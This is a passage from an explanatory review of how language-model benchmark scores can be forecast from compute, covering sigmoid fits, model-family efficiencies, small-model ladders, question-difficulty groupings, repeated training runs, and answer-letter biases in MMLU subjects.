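A good fit to known scores is weak evidence that a curve will forecast well, so Owen back-tested his. He fitted it to all but the models with the most scaled compute, then compared its predictions with those models' scores. When he extended the sigmoid by one order of magnitude of scaled compute, its predictions of the benchmark averages were off by 6 percentage points on average, and the error grew gradually as he extended the curve further.

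Whether a 6-point forecast error is good depends on where the models are on the curve. Near the midpoint for the invented family from the first section, a tenfold increase in compute adds 22 points, so a forecast of no change would miss by 22. Near the ceiling, the same increase adds less than 10 points, so a 6-point error is not much better than that of a no-change forecast.

Owen says the result holds only if some of the models in the fit have already made progress. When scores rise steeply, data from low-scoring models alone don't allow a forecast far ahead. The two invented families from the first section, with ceilings of 95% and 60%, are still hard to tell apart at 10^23 FLOP, where they score 37.8% and 35.8%. At 10^24 FLOP, they score 60% and 48%.

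Scores on single tasks are harder to forecast than average scores. Owen predicted scores on over half of the BIG-Bench tasks with an error below 10%, and his curves were more accurate than both chance and a baseline that used each task's average score. But some tasks had far larger errors, especially those whose preferred measure was multiple-choice accuracy. He suggests that earlier studies found scores unpredictable because they looked at only a few models.

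Average scores are easier to predict than subject scores, partly because errors cancel. If a forecaster missed each of MMLU's 57 subjects by about 15 points, too high on some and too low on others at random, the forecast for the average would miss by only about 2 points (15/√57). Real errors cancel less well, because a model trained on better text than the trend assumes will score above its forecast on most subjects at once.

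Owen also extended the curve beyond any existing model. If the 2023 trend continued, the BIG-Bench average would pass human level, which he put at 80%, at about 6 × 10^25 FLOP of scaled compute, with a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10^26 FLOP. These figures differ by almost a factor of ten, a wide margin for a forecast that already assumes the trend will hold.

### A separate efficiency for each model family

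Scaled compute corrects for the balance between size and text, but models with similar compute can still be very far apart. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, list scores and compute for dozens of public base models. Four of them used between 3.3 and 4.0 × 10^23 FLOP:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU score |
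|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 176 billion parameters | 3.9 × 10^23 | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 33 billion | 4.0 × 10^23 | 40.9% |
| StarCoder2, 15 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 51.4% |
| Qwen1.5, 14 billion | 3.4 × 10^23 | 69.4% |

DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder2 specialize in code, which explains some of the spread. But no single curve against compute can pass near all four points.

Ruan and colleagues let each model family have its own efficiency at turning compute into ability. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval, a programming test. They then used principal component analysis to find a few weighted combinations of the eight scores that capture most of the differences between models. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variation, and one alone captured nearly 80%. The main combination is a weighted average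 of all eight scores, with GSM8K and MMLU counting most. Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability and the other two as reasoning and programming.

Their model has two parts. Within a family f, each capability S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ_f × log10(C) + ν_f

The score on any task is then a sigmoid of a weighted sum of the capabilities, with weights β and a constant α that are the same for every family:

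accuracy = σ(β · S + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The straight line fit general capability well, explaining at least 94% of the variation within each of the 12 families that Ruan and colleagues plotted, but its slope varied widely. A tenfold increase in compute raised the measure by 0.52 for Llama 2, 0.17 for BLOOM and Pythia, and 0.13 for OPT, an earlier family from Meta. Within families, compute explained an average of 71% of the variation in MMLU scores, compared with 97% for general capability, because many of the small models scored at chance on MMLU but still differed on other tests.

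With these lines, Ruan and colleagues can express any model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. BLOOM, for example, was trained with 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If only general capability counts, its line gives 0.17 × 2.59 − 0.47 = −0.03, where 2.59 is the base-10 logarithm of its compute in units of 10^21 FLOP. The line for Llama 2 is 0.52 × log10(C) − 0.92, with C in the same units, and it reaches −0.03 at about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. By this measure, a Llama 2 model would need about an eighth of BLOOM's compute to match it.

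### Jumps redrawn as sigmoids

Ruan and colleagues applied the method to BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent. For unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, they fitted the curves only to models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. For arithmetic they cut the limit to a quarter of that, because the original limit included so many models with nearly perfect scores that the forecast was trivial. They also removed GSM8K from the inputs, since scores on a mathematics test might make arithmetic scores too easy to predict.

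The scores follow smooth curves when plotted against Llama-2-equivalent compute. The fitted curve for unscrambling words gives 1.6% at 10^22 FLOP, 11% at 10^23, 47% at 10^24 and 87% at 10^25. The curve for three-digit subtraction is much steeper, rising from 10% to 90% while compute grows about sixfold, which would look like a jump in a study whose models were spaced tenfold apart in compute.

The scores fit a sigmoid partly because the researchers chose the weights β to make them fit, so the real test is how well the curve predicts the scores of held-out models. The table gives the typical error on those models in points, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error that Ruan and colleagues report.

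| Task | Forecast from training compute | Forecast from shared capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 5 |
| Questions in Persian | 10 | 4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 13 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 11 |

Using the shared capabilities cut the error by half or more, although an error of 11 to 13 points on arithmetic is still large. The error also depends on how many capabilities the forecast uses. With one or two instead of three, it was about 60 points on subtraction. Ruan and colleagues chose three partly because it gave the best forecasts in most of their experiments, so the held-out models influenced the method they were supposed to test.

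Predictions were least accurate for transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, with a typical error of about 31 points. Wei had pointed to a kink in the loss itself on this task. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their eight benchmarks may not cover the skills the task requires.

Every back-test carries some risk of this kind, because the forecaster can see the answers while designing the method. Ruan and colleagues reduced the risk by publishing their fitted curves in May 2024 and checking them that September against 20 models released in the meantime, the largest of which was the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They report that the forecasts for the emergent tasks were accurate for these models too, but that the forecast for GSM8K without written reasoning was somewhat off.

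The method forecasts one score from other scores, which is useful for an existing model even if its developer keeps the compute secret. However, MMLU is one of the inputs here, so the method does not predict it. To forecast a model before training, a developer would also need the efficiency of its family, which takes at least two earlier models of different sizes to estimate. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their laws do not carry over directly to planning a pretraining run.

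Ruan and colleagues also ran into Owen's condition on GPQA, a multiple-choice exam in graduate-level science, where they had to raise the compute limit to include enough models that scored above chance. They left out some other new benchmarks because no open model had made real progress on them. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, raw training compute gave reasonable forecasts of the average score without correction for model family. They found this surprising and suggest that averaging over the tasks removed much of the noise.

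### Forecasting from a ladder of small models

A developer who controls the training data can avoid the differences between model families. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, trained 16 small models on the same data mixture as two larger ones, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models of the OLMo 2 family. The small "ladder" models came in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for the two larger models combined.

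The forecast runs through the loss on the task itself, meaning the penalty a model pays on the text of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. A formula of the same form as Hoffmann and colleagues' law predicts this loss from N and D, and a sigmoid then turns the loss into accuracy. Fitted to the ladder models, the formulas for MMLU are

L = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

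accuracy = 1 − 0.74 / (1 + exp(−4.83 × (L − 0.62)))

For the smaller target, with 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion tokens, the loss comes to 0.45 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.75 and the accuracy to about 52%, compared with the published forecast of 48.4%. The gap probably comes from rounding the constants to two decimals, so small errors in the exponents can move a forecast by several points.

The sigmoid drew on about 1,400 checkpoints of the ladder models, but the formula for the loss had only the 16 finished models to go on. Bhagia and colleagues scored all tasks in the cloze format:

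| Task | 7 billion: forecast | 7 billion: actual | 13 billion: forecast | 13 billion: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4% | 49.0% | 51.3% | 51.6% |
| PIQA | 81.2% | 82.0% | 82.1% | 83.0% |
| HellaSwag | 82.5% | 81.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| Social IQa | 58.7% | 59.9% | 59.9% | 61.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7% | 72.6% | 77.6% | 74.1% |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2% | 49.4% | 44.9% | 48.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6% | 84.6% | 77.2% | 87.2% |
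| ARC-Challenge | 51.5% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 63.8% |
| Average of the eight | 64.9% | 67.6% | 66.4% | 69.1% |

The MMLU forecasts missed by 0.6 and 0.3 points. The largest ladder model used about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so the forecasts extrapolated nearly two orders of magnitude to the smaller target and more than two to the larger one. Owen's 6-point error was for extrapolating a single order of magnitude.

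Forecasts for the two ARC exams were much worse, with errors of 8 to 11 points, because the formulas overestimated the loss and then underestimated the accuracy at that loss. Forecasts were generally worse on tasks where the ladder models' loss fluctuated between checkpoints. ARC-Challenge, which has 1,172 questions, had a noisier loss than MMLU, which has 14,042. The forecast of the eight-task average was off by less than 3 points for both targets, compared with about 4 for a typical single task. Averaging reduced the error only modestly because six of the eight forecasts for each target were too low, so the errors only partly cancelled.

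Bhagia and colleagues also tried a ladder that used only 0.1% of the smaller target's compute, and its MMLU forecast missed by about 12% of the true score, or about 6 points. They also tried predicting the loss from compute alone, without separate values for N and D. This made the MMLU forecasts worse because the targets had been trained on far more text than a balanced model of their size would be.

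Another version used the loss on ordinary web text instead of the task loss. For the smaller target, this cut the error on ARC-Challenge from 16.9% of the true score to 1.4%, but it made the MMLU forecasts worse. The researchers kept the task loss because they cared most about MMLU. They could compare these versions only because they already had the targets' scores, so someone forecasting a new model should expect an MMLU error larger than 0.6 points.

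### The same forecast with lettered answers

The largest ladder model already scored about 35% on MMLU in the cloze format. In the lettered format, every ladder model scored at chance on every task, so there was no relation between loss and accuracy to fit.

Bhagia and colleagues examined checkpoints of the target models. Accuracy stayed at chance early in training, rose sharply, and then grew steadily. The sharp rise came at the same point on all the tasks, at around 70,000 training steps for the smaller model and 20,000 for the larger. With the batch sizes in the paper, that is about 1.2 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had put the point of emergence for older models at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. These figures agree closely, but both target models were trained on the same data, and the step counts are approximate.

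No sigmoid could fit all three stages, so Bhagia and colleagues used only checkpoints from the steady stage. Their forecasts of the final MMLU scores were then off by 0.3 and 0.4 points. But they needed checkpoints from as far as halfway through the smaller model's training and a quarter of the way through the larger one's, so such forecasts are of little use for deciding whether to start a training run.

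The case for predictable scores is therefore compatible with much of what Wei and colleagues claimed. On this view, average scores over many tasks can be forecast once they have begun to rise. When the rise will begin is a separate question that depends partly on the exam's format.

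## What small models learn while their scores stay at chance

The explanations of the jump differ most on what happens before it. If the scoring rule or the answer format explains the jump, small models make progress that their scores don't show. Du and colleagues found no such progress before models reached a loss threshold, but they averaged their measures over the whole exam, and an average can stay flat while scores on different questions move in opposite directions.

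Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argue that this happens on MMLU. They tested 56 open models from 19 families, with five solved examples in the prompt. From the accuracy curve, they judged that scores begin to rise at about 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 2.4 times the point of emergence that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted for older models. They then examined how models below that level of compute answered different kinds of question.

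### Sorting the questions by difficulty

To measure small changes, Wu and Lo adjusted the Brier score. They rescale the probabilities of the four options so that they add up to 1, and call the correct option's share q. The score for a question is

−(1 − q)²

so a perfect answer gets 0, the worst possible answer gets −1, and a model that gives every option 25% gets −0.56. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, higher is better.

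The model in the first section that gave A 2%, B 5%, C 3% and D 1% has q = 5/11 = 0.45 when B is correct, and scores −0.30. It would get the same score if it put all the remaining probability on A, though its ordinary Brier score would rise from 0.41 to 0.60. Wu and Lo saw no reason to prefer one way of spreading probability over the wrong options to another, so they removed the terms for those options.

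Wu and Lo measured each question's difficulty by the average adjusted score that models below the line got on it. They ranked all 14,042 questions by difficulty and divided them into ten equal groups. In the easiest group, scores rose with compute, fell, and then rose again without another fall. That final rise began at roughly the compute where overall accuracy starts to climb. In the hardest group, scores fell first and rose later. Across the groups in between, the pattern changed gradually from the first to the second.

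An invented exam with two equally large groups of questions shows how this can produce a flat average. The figures are accuracies, for simplicity:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Easy questions | Hard questions | Whole exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| 10^21 | 38% | 12% | 25% |
| 10^22 | 33% | 17% | 25% |
| 10^23 | 55% | 27% | 41% |
| 10^24 | 80% | 50% | 65% |

Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that nothing happened between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP.

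Wu and Lo found similar patterns, to varying degrees, in five BIG-Bench tasks whose scores have a flat stretch. They did not find them in three tasks where scores rise steadily with compute, including HellaSwag and the ARC science questions. Most groups simply improved on those three tasks.

The result is mixed evidence for the scoring-rule view. On MMLU, the average adjusted score stayed flat and then rose sharply, much as accuracy did, so a continuous measure alone did not smooth the curve. Changes during the flat stretch became visible only after the researchers also split up the questions.

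### Knowledge or confident guessing

Wu and Lo offer a different explanation for each curve. For easy questions, they point to deep double descent, in which a network's errors fall as it grows, rise as it begins to fit noise in its training data, and fall again as it grows larger still. For hard questions, they borrow an idea from work on tasks where larger models do worse. They suggest that each hard question contains a simpler one, which models answer instead until they are capable enough to distinguish the two.

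Their example of a distraction is a physics question that asks what heat doesn't flow from. Small models gave the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 18%. They gave 29% to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be correct if the question left out "doesn't". But overlooking the negation wouldn't explain why they also gave 29% to "cold to hot ever".

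Two unrelated mechanisms would also have to cancel almost exactly to keep the average at 25%, and neither explanation gives a reason why they should. Guessing would keep the average there automatically. A model that knows nothing scores about 25% overall, so if it does better than that on some questions, it must do worse on the rest. Sorting the questions by how small models did on them then puts the lucky guesses in one group and the unlucky ones in another. The gap between the groups would widen or narrow as models became more or less confident in their guesses.

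Wu and Lo print sample questions that look a lot like this, with answers from three Pythia models trained on the same data. The table averages the models' probabilities over six questions from the easiest group and five from the hardest.

| Pythia model | Correct option, easy questions | Correct option, hard questions | Model's favorite option, all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 28% | 22% | 44% |
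| 160 million | 57% | 4% | 58% |
| 1 billion | 30% | 17% | 33% |

The middle model is the most confident of the three and the furthest from chance in both groups. The largest spreads its probability almost evenly. On a question about which food comes from cacao seeds, the middle model gave chocolate 71% and the largest gave it 32%. The largest model has six times as many parameters as the middle one and was trained on the same text, so this gap probably doesn't mean it knows less about chocolate. The middle model also gave 72% to the correct simplification of a long polynomial, which is unlikely to reflect skill at algebra.

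Eleven questions are too few to settle the question, especially since Wu and Lo picked them to illustrate the pattern. Their results on ARC and HellaSwag also need an explanation, because sorting by luck should create gaps there too. Small models may guess less on those exams, which developers usually score in the cloze format. Another reason for caution is that some results depend on how the researchers compute the scores. The U shape on hard questions fades when they plot accuracy instead of the adjusted score, and the falls on the arithmetic and Persian tasks disappear when they skip rescaling the options to add up to 1.

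A better test would use one set of models to rank the questions by difficulty and plot the scores of another set. Independent lucky guesses would then average out, but a bias that many small models share, such as choosing the letter A too often, would not. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (Paquin and Jain, 2026) estimates the difficulty of the same 14,042 questions from the answers of 1,000 open models, using a formula that allows for guessing. If the two curves kept their shapes when the questions were regrouped by those estimates, it would be much more likely that small models really learn and then unlearn some answers.

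If the curves don't hold up, the period when scores stay at chance is closer to what Du and colleagues described, in which models' confidence changes but they gain little knowledge that the multiple-choice exam can detect.

### Forecasting the rise from the groups

Wu and Lo use the groups to forecast scores above the line from models below it. The method, Slice-and-Sandwich, has four steps:

1. Sort the questions into three groups by difficulty, using only models below the line.
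2. Plot the adjusted score against the logarithm of compute and fit a curve to the easy group and another to the hard group. The easy curve is a fifth-degree polynomial, which can rise, fall and rise again. The hard curve is a second-degree one, which has a single turn.
3. Extend both curves past the line and take their average as the forecast for the whole exam.
4. Convert the adjusted score to accuracy with a straight line, also fitted to the small models.

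The conversion is the safest step, since the adjusted score and accuracy have a correlation of 0.99 on MMLU. Averaging the easy and hard curves helps offset their errors, because the easy curve tended to be too high and the hard curve too low.

On MMLU, the Slice-and-Sandwich forecast rose steeply where real scores did, while a sigmoid fitted to the accuracy of the same small models missed the rise. On arithmetic, the sigmoid did reasonably well but missed the acceleration. On a task about analogies, the sigmoid forecast a flat line, and Slice-and-Sandwich forecast a rise that was somewhat too large. Wu and Lo show these results in plots and give no error in percentage points, so they can't be compared directly with the 6-point error in Owen's back-test.

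The method only partly answers Wei's challenge, because Wu and Lo set the line by hand from the full accuracy curve, including the models whose scores they were forecasting. They also chose the shapes of the polynomials after seeing the patterns. A forecaster with only the small models wouldn't know where to put the line or which shapes to use. The result also depends heavily on the line. When Wu and Lo moved it from 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP down to 2.0 × 10^22, the fifth-degree fit for MMLU broke down. The forecast seems to need models that have already reached the bottom of the dip.

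Extending a fifth-degree polynomial beyond its data is also risky. Wu and Lo measure compute on a scale where 10^21 FLOP is 0 and each tenfold increase adds 1. In these units, an error of 0.001 in the leading coefficient shifts the curve by 0.008 at the line, near 10^22.5 FLOP, and by 0.24 at 10^24 FLOP, where scores can range only from −1 to 0.

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) also groups questions before forecasting and separates those whose scores scale predictably from the rest. Many hard questions in MATH, a mathematics test, had near-zero scores and were not in the predictable set. Grouping helps with forecasting only when scores in at least some groups have begun to change.

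### When the odds of learning change smoothly

Each of Wu and Lo's 56 points represents a single training run, as does nearly every point in the MMLU plots of 2022. Zhao and colleagues asked how those plots would change if researchers trained each model many times. Besides the Qwen2.5 experiment, in which runs of the smaller model split into two groups, they trained small transformers from scratch to add long numbers, with 200 random starts at each size. The training examples had up to 35 digits, and the test examples had 40.

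At many sizes the runs fell into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that failed. As the models grew, the most common score leapt from low to high. The share of runs that succeeded and the average score among them mostly rose gradually. An invented example shows why a jump appears. Suppose that a run scores 25% on an exam if it fails to learn the task and 60% if it succeeds:

| Model size | Chance of success | Average score over many runs | One typical run |
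|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 27% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 32% | 25% |
| 3 | 45% | 41% | 25% |
| 4 | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| 5 | 95% | 58% | 60% |

The average over many runs rises steadily. A researcher who trained each size once would see a single clean jump about 68% of the time, and it could come after any of the first four sizes. In most other cases, the curve would go up and down.

The odds that a run would learn the task did not always change smoothly. No single-layer run learned to add the longer numbers, and runs that added them very well appeared suddenly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity that the task requires. On that interpretation, the threshold view must include a lower limit, below which no run succeeds, as well as the element of luck that Baherwani and colleagues found in small Pythia models.

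Luck can also produce a U-shaped curve. In a counting task, the average score fell and then rose as the models got wider because the chance of a run succeeding fell and then recovered. The runs that did succeed kept getting better. The same effect could account for part of Wu and Lo's curves for hard questions, but they didn't repeat their runs, so we can't tell.

### What the runs imply for MMLU

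The Qwen2.5 runs connect this to exams. They split into two groups when MMLU questions made up 10% of the training mixture, and Zhao and colleagues also tried other shares. At 5%, most runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near 0%, and above 20%, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model went through the same stages at much lower shares.

The runs near 0% were not producing valid letters. The usual scoring compares only the four letters, so under it these runs would probably score near 25%, like the runs that had learned to give a letter but not to choose the right one. The flat stretch in published MMLU plots could therefore contain models at quite different stages of learning the format. This favors the format explanation. It also suggests that one lucky event could move a whole exam's average because every question depends on the same skill.

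The two groups of runs stayed separate when measured by loss on MMLU answers instead of accuracy, which is evidence against the simplest version of the view that the choice of metric creates the gap. The loss also showed clusters among the worst runs that accuracy had hidden. The distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, but that of their MMLU loss did not. Runs that predict their training text about equally well can therefore differ sharply on the exam, which counts against the simplest version of the idea that pretraining loss alone determines the score.

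The comparison between the two model sizes is harder to interpret. The larger model made five passes through its data and the smaller one made two, so extra training could account for part of the larger model's reliability. Zhao and colleagues also describe 80 runs per mixture in the main text, but their appendix gives 20 for the larger model. Neither model learned the exam from ordinary pretraining, and a mixture that is 10% exam questions is very different from a web corpus.

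Results from older models somewhat limit how large a role luck could play. Four models from the earlier tables (two GPT-3 versions, the small Chinchilla and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia) used between 8 × 10^21 and 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and all scored within about a point of chance. If each had a 50% probability of learning the task, all four would fail only one time in sixteen. StableLM 2 used compute in the same range and scored 40%, but its developer had rewritten some of its training text to resemble question answering.

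The evidence is less clear for models trained with several times more compute. Falcon scored 28% at 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, while Llama 2 scored 46% at 8.4 × 10^22. Falcon's training run might have been unlucky, or its training text might have contained less practice with lettered answers. Only training the same model repeatedly on the same data could distinguish these explanations, and few developers would pay for that at this size.

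## Which exam subjects rise above chance first

The explanations of the flat stretch imply different patterns across subjects. If small models fail mainly because they can't handle lettered answers, every subject should rise above chance at about the same training compute. If they fail mainly because they lack knowledge, subjects should rise one after another, starting with those the models know best.

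### Gains by category

MMLU's subjects fall into four categories, and Wei and colleagues compared how much each gained between the second-largest and largest Gopher and Chinchilla models. Social science and the humanities gained most, and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) gained least. The subject scores in *Scaling Language Models* and in the paper by Hoffmann and colleagues give these averages, with every subject counting equally:

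| Category | Subjects | Gopher, 7.1 billion parameters | Gopher, 280 billion | Chinchilla, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 12 | 31% | 71% | 79% |
| Humanities | 13 | 28% | 66% | 73% |
| Other (mainly health and business) | 14 | 31% | 63% | 70% |
| STEM | 18 | 30% | 48% | 54% |

The small Gopher's averages are within about 3 points of each other, so the table shows which categories improved most but not which began improving first.

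### The seven early subjects

According to Wei's later list, the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla already scored above chance in professional medicine, anatomy and five high-school subjects: statistics, psychology, macroeconomics, microeconomics, and government and politics. Wei left out six subjects: abstract algebra, college mathematics, high school mathematics, college chemistry, college computer science and global facts.

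Wei and colleagues had written that the 7-billion-parameter models scored around 25% in all four categories. The two claims are compatible, because a few early subjects have little effect on a category's average. Four of the seven early subjects belong to social science. If those four averaged 35% and the other eight social-science subjects averaged 25%, the category would average 28%, which is hard to tell from chance on a plot that runs from 0 to 100%.

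The list is hard to check. Wei refers readers to Hoffmann and colleagues for the scores, but their table of subject results covers only the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and the largest Gopher. He also gives no cutoff for "above chance". The 2022 survey listed 30 subjects for the large Chinchilla, compared with 44 in the later list. Some omissions are odd. The large Chinchilla scored 51% on both college chemistry and college computer science, six standard errors above chance, yet Wei left them out and included formal logic at 33.3%. He may have wanted subjects whose scores stayed flat before rising. College computer science doesn't fit that pattern in the Gopher family, where the 1.4-billion-parameter model already scored 40%.

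Sampling error makes any such list uncertain. On a subject with 100 questions, a score below about 34% is within two standard errors of chance and can't be distinguished from guessing. For high school psychology, which has 545 questions, the threshold is about 29%. Random guessing would exceed the threshold in one of the 57 subjects on average. The 7.1-billion-parameter Gopher exceeded it in 21, so random guessing doesn't explain its scores.

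Those 21 subjects include five of Wei's seven. Gopher scored 27.7% on macroeconomics and 23.9% on microeconomics, both within the range expected from guessing. Two models of the same size from the same company thus differ in which subjects rise above chance first.

### A habit of answering D

Sampling error is not the only problem. *When Benchmarks are Targets*, a 2024 study of how small changes to a test affect model rankings, lists how often each letter is correct in each subject. In several subjects one letter is right far more than a quarter of the time. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) gives the following figures for Wei's seven, shown here beside the small Gopher's scores:

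| Subject | Most frequent correct letter | Share of questions | Gopher, 7.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school statistics | D | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| Professional medicine | D | 44.9% | 39.7% |
| High school government and politics | D | 36.8% | 38.9% |
| High school macroeconomics | D | 36.4% | 27.7% |
| High school psychology | D | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| High school microeconomics | D | 34.9% | 23.9% |
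| Anatomy | C | 33.3% | 36.3% |

D is the most common correct answer in six of the seven subjects on Wei's list. All six are among the 12 subjects where D is most often the correct answer, and seven subjects drawn at random would typically include only one or two of those 12. A small Chinchilla model that tended to answer D would have produced a list much like Wei's, even with no knowledge of economics.

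Gopher's score on high school statistics is exactly what it would get by answering D every time. The solved examples in the prompt are a likely reason. In the exam's standard set, four of the five statistics answers are D, as are four of the five in professional medicine. Elementary mathematics is the only other subject where four examples share a letter. That letter is B, which is the right answer to 25.7% of that subject's test questions, and Gopher scored 26.2%. If DeepMind used the standard examples, Gopher may have been copying the most common letter in them.

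*When Benchmarks are Targets* also tested whether the answer letters in the examples matter. The researchers rearranged the answers so that the correct one had the same letter in all five examples, then scored the models on three subjects. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 22% when that letter was A and 34% when it was D.

A stricter test compares the small Gopher with a guesser who always picks the subject's most common answer letter. The model beat this guesser by more than two standard errors only on US foreign policy, where it scored 38% against the guesser's 28%. The test is harsh because nobody knows the best letter in advance, but it leaves very little evidence about which subject the model learned first.

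Category averages have the same weakness. According to Zheng and colleagues, D is the correct answer to 31.1% of social-science questions, 28.9% of STEM questions and 24.2% of humanities questions. A model that always answered D would therefore appear to have begun learning social science but not the humanities.

### Whether the order repeats

Comparing two model sizes shows only whether a subject rises above chance by 7 billion or by 70 billion parameters, and most subjects fall in the second group. Checkpoints from a single training run give a finer order. *The Fine Line* (2024), a study of how abilities develop during pretraining, reports category scores at 20 points between 50 billion and 1 trillion training tokens. The "other" category stayed above 33% from 550 billion tokens onward, the humanities from 600 billion and STEM from 750 billion. At 1 trillion tokens, their scores were 50%,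 40% and 36%. The overall average of 43% implies about 50% for social science.

In this run, the last of the three categories rose above chance with only about 1.4 times as much compute as the first, and the gaps between their scores widened afterwards. That fits a shared obstacle, such as the lettered format, that disappears for all subjects at nearly the same time. The model's knowledge of each subject would then determine how fast that score rises. Bhagia and colleagues saw similarly close timing across eight different exams.

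Scores at the early checkpoints are too noisy to rank the subjects. STEM scores swung between 24% and 30% during the first 400 billion tokens, although the standard error on 3,018 questions is only 0.8 points. A model would produce swings of about this size if the answer letter it chose most often changed from one checkpoint to the next.

Among models that have clearly left chance, the broad order does repeat. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its first models of that name, lists subject scores for four sizes of LLaMA beside those of earlier models:

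| Subject | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion | Gopher, 280 billion | Chinchilla, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World religions | 55.0% | 67.8% | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| High school world history | 56.0% | 66.2% | 75.1% | 85.2% |
| International law | 55.5% | 62.8% | 77.7% | 90.9% |
| Professional law | 34.5% | 38.0% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| College chemistry | 26.0% | 30.0% | 45.0% | 51.0% |
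| Formal logic | 29.0% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 33.3% |
| College mathematics | 34.5% | 32.0% | 37.0% | 32.0% |

All four models did best on religion, history and international law, and none did well on formal logic or college mathematics. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA already scored 51.2% on international law and 40.9% on world history, but neither is among Wei's seven early subjects. The table's ranking is therefore more trustworthy than Wei's, though it reflects how high scores on each subject are at a given scale more than when they first rose above chance.

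Newer small models also do much better on some subjects than on others. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) reports a wide spread across subjects for six Gemma and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters, and argues that researchers should not treat the exam's questions as interchangeable when calculating the uncertainty of a score.

### Why some subjects lag

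One explanation is that some subjects appear more often in the training data. Web text contains a lot about history, religion and politics, and *Scaling Language Models* reports that Gopher's largest gains came in subjects that depend on knowledge, such as medicine, history, politics and sociology. But none of these studies counted how often each subject appears, so the evidence is indirect.

In *UrduMMLU* (2026), an Urdu-language exam, models did better on STEM than on humanities questions about Urdu language and culture, and Urdu literature was hard for every model. Humanities subjects are therefore not easy in themselves, and models probably do well on the English ones because their training data contains so much about those subjects. The Urdu and English exams have different questions, though, so some of the reversal may come from how hard the Urdu questions are. *STEMVerse* (2026) also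 attributes differences between small models in science to training data, but its example is weak. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beat the slightly larger Llama 3.1 on inorganic chemistry by 25.1% to 21.4%, and the inference about data comes from the scores alone.

The need for calculation explains more of the lag within STEM. Scores in high school biology rose by 42 points between the 7.1- and 280-billion-parameter Gophers, as much as in a typical social-science subject. But scores in high school mathematics didn't rise. The four Gopher models, from smallest to largest, scored 27.0%, 24.8%, 23.0% and 23.7%, all within one standard error of chance. *Scaling Language Models* concluded that larger models were unlikely to learn high school mathematics or abstract algebra spontaneously.

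The large Gopher and Chinchilla models both scored higher on conceptual physics, which asks mainly about principles, than on high school physics, which often requires working out a number. Gopher scored 49.4% on conceptual physics and 33.8% on high school physics, and Chinchilla scored 67.2% and 36.4%. A model that must give its answer in the next token can't write out a calculation, and scores in subjects that require one improve a lot when models can reason in writing first.

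Some subjects lag for reasons other than calculation. Global facts tests recall of things like literacy rates and public opinion, and Chinchilla scored only 39% on it. Paquin and Jain found that models' ability on STEM questions and their ability on other questions were almost perfectly correlated (0.965 across 1,000 models). The features that make a question hard differ more between the two groups. Questions with many names are harder in STEM, but in other subjects the names seem to help models recall the answer. Stronger models also lost more accuracy than weaker ones as questions required more steps of reasoning.

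Some subjects may lag because their questions barely separate stronger models from weaker ones. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates each question's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with a model's ability. A value of 0 means that stronger models do no better on the question. The average is 0.17 for abstract algebra, 0.24 for college mathematics, 0.26 for global facts, 0.50 for college chemistry and 0.60 for college computer science. These are five of the six subjects that Wei left out. The average is higher for anatomy (1.06) and US foreign policy (1.81). Low discrimination might reflect bad questions, or questions that were still too hard for all the models tested.

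Bad questions hold down virology scores. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an audit of the answer key, found errors in 57% of the virology questions it sampled, compared with an estimated 6.49% across the whole exam. The listed answer was wrong in 33% of the virology sample, so a model that knew all the virology would score no more than about 67%. Chinchilla's 53.6% is therefore closer to the maximum than it appears.

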